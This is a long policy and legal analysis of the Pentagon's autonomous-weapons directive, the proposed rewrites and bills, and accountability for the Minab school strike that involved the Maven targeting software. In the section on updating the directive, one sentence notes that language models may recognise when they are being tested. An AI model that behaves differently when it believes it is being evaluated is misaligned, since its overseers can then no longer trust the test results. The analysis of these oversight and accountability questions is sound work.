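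This vagueness makes sense because any fixed level of human judgment would be too strict for some weapons or too lax for others. The crew of a Phalanx gun can't approve every shot at an incoming missile, while the operator of a slow drone over a town can look at each target. But without a definition, it is hard to say that any weapon clearly fails the requirement. One critic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

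The other requirements are more concrete. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. The choice of threshold greatly affects how much testing is needed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, for example, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

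The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. If the enemy is jamming a drone's radio, the drone can't get that input and has to break off. This duty applies only when the weapon can't keep within its limits, so a drone that loses its link inside its permitted area, with time left, may keep looking for targets.

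The interface must show operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take by itself. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would have had difficulty meeting this requirement, because an order to ready the launchers also caused one to fire. The interface must also report the system's status. This would have helped the new watch on the USS Gettysburg, who did not know that the ship's identification equipment was faulty. The armed services must certify that operators have completed suitable training, and must review that training periodically.

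The directive ties the limits to what commanders and operators intend, so it requires a kind of validation as well as verification. But officials review a weapon long before its first battle, perhaps before anyone knows who will command it or where. They can only compare the design with what a future commander would probably want.

### One drone goes through the review

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over 100 square kilometres for up to 40 minutes and attacks any enemy air-defence vehicle of one of three models. The drone does not need approval for each attack, and it keeps operating if it loses its radio link.

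The Army first has to work out whether the drone needs a senior review. The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, by attacking objects such as missiles in sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects
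- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The drone fits none of the exemptions. A Patriot defending a base against missiles in automatic mode, under supervision, would probably fit the second. That exemption makes sense because such attacks leave little time to respond, but it covers the type of weapon behind some of the best-documented friendly-fire deaths. Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review, but they don't need the senior officials' approval.

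The first exemption depends on how the Army intends to use the drone. If the Army said that an operator would always select the targets, it could avoid the senior review even if the drone's software could select them itself, as the Altius's can. Commanders would need approval to use such a weapon autonomously later, but the directive does not specifically require a technical lock on the autonomous mode.

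Since the imagined drone is openly autonomous, it needs approval twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | the design allows for it | demonstrations with the real interface and training confirm it |
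| Testing | plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | tests under those conditions, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Safety | the design minimises failures and their consequences | safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changed conditions |
| Law | preliminary legal review | completed legal review |

At the first stage, the Army mostly presents designs and plans. The officials also have to verify that the drone's method of selecting targets and the Army's plan for using it together account for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They might ask what the drone does when a civilian lorry parks next to a missile launcher. At the second stage, the Army has to bring test results, for example from runs against decoys and through smoke. The Army may field the drone only if the officials approve it.

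Suppose they approve the drone and the manufacturer then retrains its recognition software every month. Testers must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features. The drone needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Retraining on a few hundred extra photographs of vehicles in snow probably wouldn't require a new review, but adding supply trucks to the list of targets should. A long series of small updates is harder to judge, because together they could produce a very different weapon even if none is large enough to require a review.

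The Army could also avoid the review through a waiver. In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the requirement. The directive does not define "urgent" or specify when a waiver expires. A waiver removes the senior review, but not the duties to test the weapon and allow for human judgment. Keeping those duties may make little practical difference, because senior officials would no longer have to check whether the Army had carried them out. Congress has since included a provision on autonomous weapons waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

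### The June 2026 order to rewrite it

The directive is the department's own policy, so the government can change it without Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the department did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum does not require the department to publish the update, and it orders a classified annex on sensitive matters.

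The memorandum gives few clues about what the new version will contain. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it requires rigorous testing, makes commanders accountable for lawful use, and does not order the department to drop the senior review.

The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". It refers instead to AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. This could be tougher than the 2023 directive if it means that someone must be able to monitor and correct a weapon while it is operating, because nobody can do that with a drone that has lost its radio link. But it could also mean only that the Army can fix the software after the drone has attacked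 the wrong vehicle. When a new text appears, the most important thing to check will be whether it keeps the rule on human judgment, the duty to stop or ask, and the two rounds of approval.

There is a reasonable case for updating the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires tests of whether AI is robust, but it does not address problems such as language models recognising when they are being tested. A yearly review would also suit a technology that changes this quickly.

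Senator Ruben Gallego objected mainly to the speed of the update. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update that weakened the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked whether the department had assessed this risk, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He asked for answers by 26 June.

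### What Congress would change

Several senators want to write limits on autonomous weapons into law, which the department could not revise by itself. The most influential proposal is the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. It copies much of the directive but changes some important parts.

| | Directive of 2023 | Coons–Reed bill |
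|---|---|---|
| Approval before development | three senior officials | under secretary for research and engineering |
| Approval before fielding | three senior officials | the same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | until the weapon or its use changes substantially | three years |
| Banned uses | none | deciding to launch a nuclear weapon; lethal force without appropriate human judgment; some domestic surveillance |
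| Waiver | senior review, for urgent military need | updated legal review, for a real conflict or compelling national interest |
| Report to Congress | none required | every year until 2037 |

The three-year limit is an improvement because it would catch a weapon that had changed through many small updates. Replacing three approvals with one is riskier. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for developing new technology and would no longer need the agreement of the official responsible for policy.

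The bill also doesn't settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. It divides weapons into two levels, those that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail and those that pose a moderate to high risk, but doesn't establish what a person has to do at either level. Its ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment is therefore vague in the same way as the directive.

The bill is stricter than the directive on supervision. It requires people to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons with AI, which the Army couldn't do with the imagined drone once the enemy jammed its radio. The bill allows an exception if the defence secretary finds after a review that the weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. The review would require the department to compare autonomous weapons with others, much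 as CNA asks.

The bill is weaker than the directive on air defence. The directive exempts some weapons only from the senior review, but the bill would also exempt weapons from its testing requirements, including supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks. The directive would still require tests of these weapons, but the department could drop that rule.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft of the yearly defence act on 10 June, with the Republican majority's agreement. The committee's version is more specific about human control. It requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If they survive the explosion, these records would help with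 a problem seen in Ukraine, where little may remain to explain an attack. The committee also wants a central register of failures and near misses, which could reveal a fault before it kills anyone if units report honestly.

The House committee's version is less detailed and gives the Pentagon more freedom. It tells the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. However, it also addresses a gap in the directive, which does not apply to software that isn't itself a weapon system. The department would have to write guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a final version of the act.

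### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the twelfth combatant command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes its purpose as fixing a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

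A memo of 30 November, reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the command's leader and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command and give it "some test and evaluation authorities", a staff member told Breaking Defense (2026). The command would then help test weapons it also wanted in service quickly, so a strong outside tester would become more important.

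That outside tester is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the directive, it oversees standards for realistic tests, judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, and decides what data to collect after fielding. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Liang reports that the department's budget request for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft, however, would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy. With fewer staff, the office can still approve the same number of tests, but it will have less time to check for problems such as a simulator that left out snow or a manufacturer that reported only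 its successes.

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also causes deaths. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a defence that arrives after a year of paperwork may be useless. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*.

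Suppose a new weapon would save five soldiers a month and a review delays it by four months. The delay leads to 20 deaths. If the review has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, it saves five lives on average, and the Army would do better to skip it. If the fault could kill 300 people, the review saves 30 lives on average and is worth the delay. In peacetime, the same delay would lead to almost no deaths. This supports a waiver for real emergencies but not a general weakening of the review. The calculation assumes that the Army already knows how many soldiers the weapon will save, which the tests are partly meant to find out.

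A supervised system that protects a base by shooting down drones is already exempt from the senior review, so other approval procedures must be causing the delay. This weakens the counter-drone argument against the review. For weapons that need the review, the department does not appear to have published how long it takes, and outsiders can't tell whether it has held up anything troops needed.

The case for keeping the review is that it forces a programme to show its evidence to people who can refuse approval before the weapon reaches a battlefield. Tests alone are not enough, since exercises revealed the Patriot's identification problems before 2003 but the problems were not fixed. If the department abolished the senior review, internal tests and legal reviews would remain, but nothing else in the directive requires three senior officials to weigh the risks of an autonomous weapon together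 and approve it.

### How many weapons the Pentagon has reviewed

There is no public count of senior review approvals, refusals or waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons they had reviewed or would review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" on the subject.

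The department has good reasons to keep some details secret. If an enemy learned that a drone had failed its tests in smoke, the enemy would use smoke. But yearly totals of reviews, approvals, refusals, waivers and exemptions would reveal very little, and they would help outsiders judge the system. Forty approvals and no refusals might mean that the services submit only good weapons, or that the officials approve everything. Many waivers would suggest that claims of urgent need had become routine. The number of reviews would be hard to interpret without the number of exemptions, because a department that classified most of its drones as semi-autonomous would have few weapons to review. The services are supposed to document each exemption, so the department should be able to count them.

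## Who answers for a wrongful strike: the Minab school

In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, software that helps people choose targets and so falls outside Directive 3000.09. On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156, including 120 pupils. People approved the strike, so we can use the case to examine who is responsible when humans decide, and then what would change if a weapon had chosen the school by itself.

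### Old data and bypassed warnings

The school building was once part of the adjacent naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016, when the Iranians put up a fence, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

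The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies American forces with data on foreign military sites, still listed the building as part of the base. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites CNN's sources as saying that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used that outdated information to set the missiles' coordinates. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the note went unseen and that the military's systems did not exchange the information.

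The most serious allegation came in July. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for preparing targets had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The California broadcaster KEYT, citing CNN, reported that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and a warning that data are old is much weaker than a warning that a building is a school. But if their account is true, the commanders knew they were taking a risk.

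The government has published very little. The New York Times (2026) reported that by March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded only that the strike "correlated" with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). In July members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been almost finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released the report by 26 November, according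 to Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026).

### What Maven contributed

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and drafts attack plans, including the choice of munition. Anthropic's Claude was embedded in the system. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is not publicly known whether the system suggested the school or the school came from a list that people had drawn up before the war.

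Accounts of AI's share of the blame have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said the error was human. According to Bloomberg, the unreleased Pentagon report attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI. Both accounts may be true. The wrong label came from a database, not from AI, but officers may have trusted Maven to make checks that analysts used to make. Just Security warns that such software can give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

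Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike ("Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...", The Next Web, June 2026). It is believable that he doesn't know, because Anthropic has no access to the military's prompts, and only the Pentagon can establish whether Claude had a role.

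### The treaties that bind the two countries

The United States and Iran are parties to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Those conventions mainly protect people in enemy hands, such as prisoners and civilians under occupation, and contain few rules about bombing. The detailed rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which both countries signed but neither ratified.

The main targeting rules bind them anyway as customary law, which states create by following a practice they believe is obligatory, because they believe it is. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, the military lawyer Boothby (2026) concludes that the Protocol's bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects bind all states, and that the strike appears to have breached them.

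Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The court therefore has no jurisdiction over what Americans did in Minab unless Iran accepts it by a special declaration or the UN Security Council refers the case. A declaration would also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the United States can veto a referral. The Statute still matters because its definitions of war crimes are the most widely used.

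### The state

A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations and is attributable to it. The acts of its armed forces are always attributable to the state. It can be responsible even if nobody acted with a guilty mind, unless the particular obligation requires one.

*Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, points out that the school was the direct object of a precision strike, so the government cannot defend the deaths as incidental damage from an attack on the base. The government's best defence is the American view that an attack is lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military. Whether the belief was reasonable depends on how thoroughly officers checked the target, as the duty of precaution requires.

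That defence looks weak on the known facts. The building was a fixed target, the change was about a decade old, and unclassified satellite images showed it. The Pentagon also cannot easily argue that it lacked the means to check. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and that these positions disappeared under Hegseth. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that Bloomberg's account of the review also lists staffing cuts among the causes. Erfan's source is a partisan newsletter, and its headline implies that AI was the only cause.

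If the United States breached its obligations, it owes full reparation, including compensation. Iran has no obvious court in which to claim reparation, because in 2019 the United States ended the treaty that Iran had used to sue it at the International Court of Justice.

### The people in the chain

For the officer who approved the target, the closest offence in the Rome Statute is intentionally directing an attack against civilian objects. The Statute requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and judges at the International Criminal Court have read that phrase to require virtual certainty. An officer who believed that the building was part of a naval base did not intend to attack a school, however careless he was. Just Security concludes that a mistake caused by outdated data "falls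 well short" of the test.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission wrote that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*. The article also says the mission found that the school was intentionally targeted. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* explains that the building was the intended point of impact, which does not mean that anyone knew it was a school.

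The two analyses differ mostly because they apply different law. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack for wars between states, but customary law does, and many lawyers think recklessness is enough for it. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare also argues that sufficient recklessness could make the strike a war crime. The Just Security analysis predates the July reports of bypassed warnings, which considerably strengthen the argument based on recklessness. Those reports would still not satisfy the Rome Statute, because knowing that a file is old falls well short of being virtually certain that it is wrong. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings, which are not legally binding.

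Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is also responsible for crimes by his forces if he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security gives a test that is harder to meet, that the commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but the Statute applies that wording only to civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary. The difference matters little at Minab, because both tests require a crime by a subordinate, and there may be none if every officer below the commander honestly thought the building was a naval facility. A commander who personally ordered the warnings bypassed would have to answer for that decision directly.

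The timing of the missiles could change this. Just Security describes children moving to a prayer room after the first hit and the principal telephoning parents before the next missile struck. Anyone who saw the result of the first hit before releasing another missile may have known much more than the planners. But an injured teacher quoted by Airwars said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, which would have left almost no time to reassess.

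The people who maintained the data were further from the decision, and their legal position depends on whose job it was to correct the label. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 seems to have done his or her part. Dereliction of duty, under American military law, is a more realistic charge than any under the Rome Statute. It requires that a person had a duty, knew or had good reason to know of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It does not require intent to hit a school. But the charge applies only to uniformed personnel, and many intelligence staff are civilians. The duty must also have belonged to a particular person. If the two databases were never connected and nobody was assigned to connect them, a court-martial could not convict anyone for that failure.

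The developer is the least likely to face a criminal charge. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies. An engineer who supplied software would be guilty of assisting a crime under the Rome Statute only if he acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and nothing suggests that anyone at Palantir or Anthropic did. Civil claims against manufacturers face different rules and obstacles.

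### If a weapon had chosen the school

If Central Command had instead launched an autonomous weapon with orders to find and destroy naval facilities in Minab, and the weapon had used the same outdated database to pick the school, no officer would have approved that building as a target.

| | The actual strike | The weapon chose the school |
|---|---|---|
| State | responsible if it failed to take feasible precautions | the same |
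| Commander, for others' crimes | possible only if a subordinate committed one | a weapon cannot commit one |
| Approving officer | approved this building on bad data | approved an area and a kind of target |
| Those who kept the data | supplied the wrong label | the same, and perhaps the training images |
| Developer | no known criminal purpose | the same, though its design shaped the choice |

The state's position barely changes, because a weapon its forces launch is part of their conduct. Iran would have the same claim and the same difficulty finding a court to hear it.

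The approving officer's position changes most. In the actual case, an investigator can ask what information the officer saw about the building and what the officer did to check it. In the altered case, the officer may never have heard of the building. Intent to attack a civilian object becomes even harder to prove, unless someone launches the weapon knowing that it will hit civilians, in which case the weapon is the means of the crime, as a bomb would be.

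The officer still has a duty of precaution but has to perform it earlier. If the area contains 40 buildings labelled as naval facilities, someone must check all 40 labels before the launch or limit the weapon to buildings whose labels are current. An officer who checks none has arguably been more careless than one who failed to check one school. Prosecutors would therefore have a weaker case on intent and possibly a stronger one on recklessness or dereliction, if the launch records survive.

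### A system that is wrong once in fifty times

Suppose a commander fields a targeting system that he knows misidentifies one target in fifty, so that it labels something military when it isn't. He relies on it for 1,000 strikes. On average 20 of them will hit the wrong thing. The chance that all 1,000 are correct is

0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

or about two in a billion. The commander can therefore be practically certain that some strikes will go wrong, although the risk in any single strike is only 2 per cent.

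A commander who is nearly certain that some strikes in a campaign will be wrong probably does not, for that reason alone, intend to attack civilians. A prosecutor might argue otherwise, because wrong strikes "will occur in the ordinary course of events" over the whole campaign. But the offence concerns an attack directed at civilians, and in each attack the commander has good reason to think the target is military. If near-certainty that some strikes will be wrong were enough, almost every general in a long war would be a war criminal, since human analysts make mistakes too.

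Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk, so it depends on what the commander could have done about the 2 per cent error rate. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target with a recent image and catches four errors in five. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20, and would cut the expected number of wrong strikes from 20 to 4. Skipping that check looks reckless when the targets are buildings, which will still be there the next day. When the target is a mobile launcher about to fire a missile at a city, a ten-minute delay may lead to more deaths than the check would prevent, and the same 2 per cent risk may be lawful as long as the expected civilian harm isn't excessive.

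The average error rate can also hide where the errors are. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 targets are former military sites and all 20 errors fall among them. For these sites, the system is wrong half the time. A commander who knows this and strikes one without checking it accepts a 50% chance of error. Under existing law, if there is doubt whether a school or other building normally used for civilian purposes is serving the enemy's forces, attackers must presume that it is not.

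Real systems may be worse than one error in fifty. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts scored 84 per cent. These figures aren't rates of wrongful strikes, because they measure recognition in images, and staff are supposed to make further checks before anyone fires. And at Minab the fault lay in a database, not in image recognition. But given these figures, a commander who skipped the further checks could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. If the unreleased report shows that commanders knew how often old labels are wrong, the case for recklessness will be much stronger than it is on present evidence.

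### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

Philosophers foresaw part of this problem before such weapons existed. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict it. Some of the harm it does will then be no one's fault.

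Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without that responsibility treats them as vermin. He considered whether the programmer, the commander or the machine could be held responsible, and rejected all three. The programmer may have warned the army of the weapon's limits, and a commander cannot fairly be blamed for choices he does not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

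*Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, argued that command responsibility does not fit a subordinate that cannot commit a crime, such as an autonomous weapon. It also argued that immunities and the difficulty of proving a defect would block most civil suits. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on such weapons.

Critics reply that responsibility belongs to whoever deploys the weapon. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is clearly to blame if it bites a child, even if they couldn't predict which one. The example of one error in fifty supports this reply. The commander could not foresee which 20 strikes would go wrong, but he knew roughly how many would and could have ordered the checks. Sparrow's argument still applies to a failure that nobody could have expected after careful tests. Even then, it is unclear that war requires someone to blame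 for every death. When a bridge collapses although its engineers did everything right, most people call it an accident.

Treating recklessness as sufficient for a war crime would close much of the legal gap, which is why the UN mission's reasoning matters beyond Minab. It would cover officers who ignore a known fault, but not those who are merely negligent. Judges would have to decide afterwards how much risk was justified in a battle, with knowledge that the officer didn't have. States that expect to fight are unlikely to accept that readily.

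States can compensate victims even when no one is guilty. In 2016 Crootof proposed that states should pay for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. She called these violations "war torts", after tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause. She later extended the idea to lawful acts of war that harm civilians. Her article on Minab explains that this is needed because international law punishes wilful crimes and holds states responsible for wrongful acts, but gives victims nothing for an accident that broke no rule. Even after a violation, individual families have no guarantee of payment.

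A rough precedent dates from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. A standing system could be faster, and would give armies a financial reason to check. If each of the 20 wrong strikes killed ten people and cost $300,000 a death, the check that removes 16 of them would save $48 million for 167 hours of work. But $48 million is a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget, and a rich state might pay and carry on, so war torts would help the families more than they would deter wrongful strikes.

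Strikes without autonomous weapons often go unpunished as well. An American aircraft killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, and the military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. In 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and nobody was punished. Crootof cites research that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. So the accountability gap isn't unique to autonomous weapons, and banning them would leave most of it open. That is a poor argument for widening it, though, because after Kunduz investigators could at least identify the people who chose the building and ask them why.

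Human approval can also become a formality. Witnesses told Congress in September that it may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Automation bias makes it harder to blame the person who clicked "approve", especially if superiors gave that person a minute per target. In that case, the superiors should bear more of the responsibility.

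### Legal reviews and software that changes

States can also try to prevent unlawful strikes before a weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article, but its own policy has required such reviews since 1974. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it inherently causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target.

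A Tomahawk passes that last test easily. At Minab the missiles apparently hit exactly where planners had aimed them, so no review of the missile could have saved the children. The problem was the data and how people used them. A state that reviews only weapons may never examine software like Maven. Lawyers have a good argument that such software is a "means or method of warfare", since it influences which buildings an army attacks and so affects the outcome at least as much as the warhead does.

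Software creates a second difficulty because it changes after the review. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews advises states to repeat them when a modification alters a weapon's function. That works for a new warhead, but software is updated often, and a small test may not show which updates matter. Suppose the reviewed version mistakes 20 of 1,000 civilian buildings for military ones, and an updated version mistakes 30 of another 1,000. Chance typically produces a difference of about √(20 + 30) ≈ 7, so the ten extra errors are only weak evidence that the update is worse. With 10,000 buildings in each test and the same error rates, the counts would be about 200 and 300. That difference of 100 is far larger than the 22 or so that chance would typically produce, so the reviewers could be confident that the update was worse.

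Such tests would not have caught the error at Minab, because data can become wrong without any change to the software. The label was accurate when someone entered it but became wrong after Iranians built a fence. Reviewers can deal with this only by attaching conditions to their approval. They could require, for instance, that the system block any strike on a building unless a person has confirmed its use within the past 90 days. Identifying a school is hard for a computer, but this rule only requires it to compare two dates, so engineers could enforce it as reliably as an altitude limit.

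The Pentagon's platform reportedly had the warning but not the lock, so commanders could ignore the warning and proceed. A lock that only a named officer can override would slow the first days of a war, but it would also leave a record of who decided that the old data were good enough. An officer in a hurry could still confirm a building without looking at it, but prosecuting one officer for a false confirmation is much easier than prosecuting a whole headquarters for ignoring a warning.

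## Lawsuits over faulty weapons: Boyle, Koohi and Smith

If a weapon kills a soldier on its own side, there may be no crime to prosecute, but the family can still seek compensation in a civil court from the government that used the weapon or the company that made it. They usually need to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, rather than intent. American law blocks nearly all such claims against the government and many against the company, while British law leaves more room to sue the government.

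### Why American service members can seldom sue the government

People can sue the US government only where it has consented. Congress consented to most negligence claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, with a list of exceptions. The list has no general exception for injured soldiers, but the Supreme Court in effect added one in *Feres v. United States* (1950).

The ruling covered three cases. One soldier had died in a barracks fire, allegedly because of a defective heating plant. Another had already left the Army when surgeons found a 30-inch Army towel in his stomach from an earlier operation. A third had died after allegedly negligent treatment by Army surgeons. The Court held that the government is not liable to service members for injuries "incident to service". It reasoned that no private employer has comparable power over its workers, that a soldier's rights should not depend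 on which state the Army sends him to, and that Congress had already provided military benefits. The widow in the third case stood to receive more than $22,000 in benefits and could have won at most $15,000 in court.

This rule clearly applies to a drone operator who dies on duty because his own drone attacks him, whether in training or in battle. His family would receive benefits, but no court would decide whether the Army had been careless.

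Lawyers still argue about Feres. Figley (2019), a law teacher who testified to Congress, defended it as a good-faith reading of what legislators had intended. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a 1987 dissent that it was wrongly decided. In 2019 Congress let service members claim compensation for malpractice in military hospitals, but the change does not cover weapons.

### When the maker escapes liability

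Because of Feres, an American family usually has to sue the manufacturer. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia during a training exercise in 1983 but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father blamed the manufacturer, Sikorsky, for an escape hatch that opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

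By five votes to four, the Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved "reasonably precise specifications".
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Scalia's opinion started from an exception in the Tort Claims Act that protects the government's discretionary decisions. Choosing a weapon's design is such a decision because it often involves trading safety against combat effectiveness. If juries could make contractors pay for the government's choice, they would raise their prices and the government would end up paying. The conditions on specifications ensure that an official considered the feature. Without the duty to warn, a company could benefit from hiding a danger, since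 disclosing it might lose the contract.

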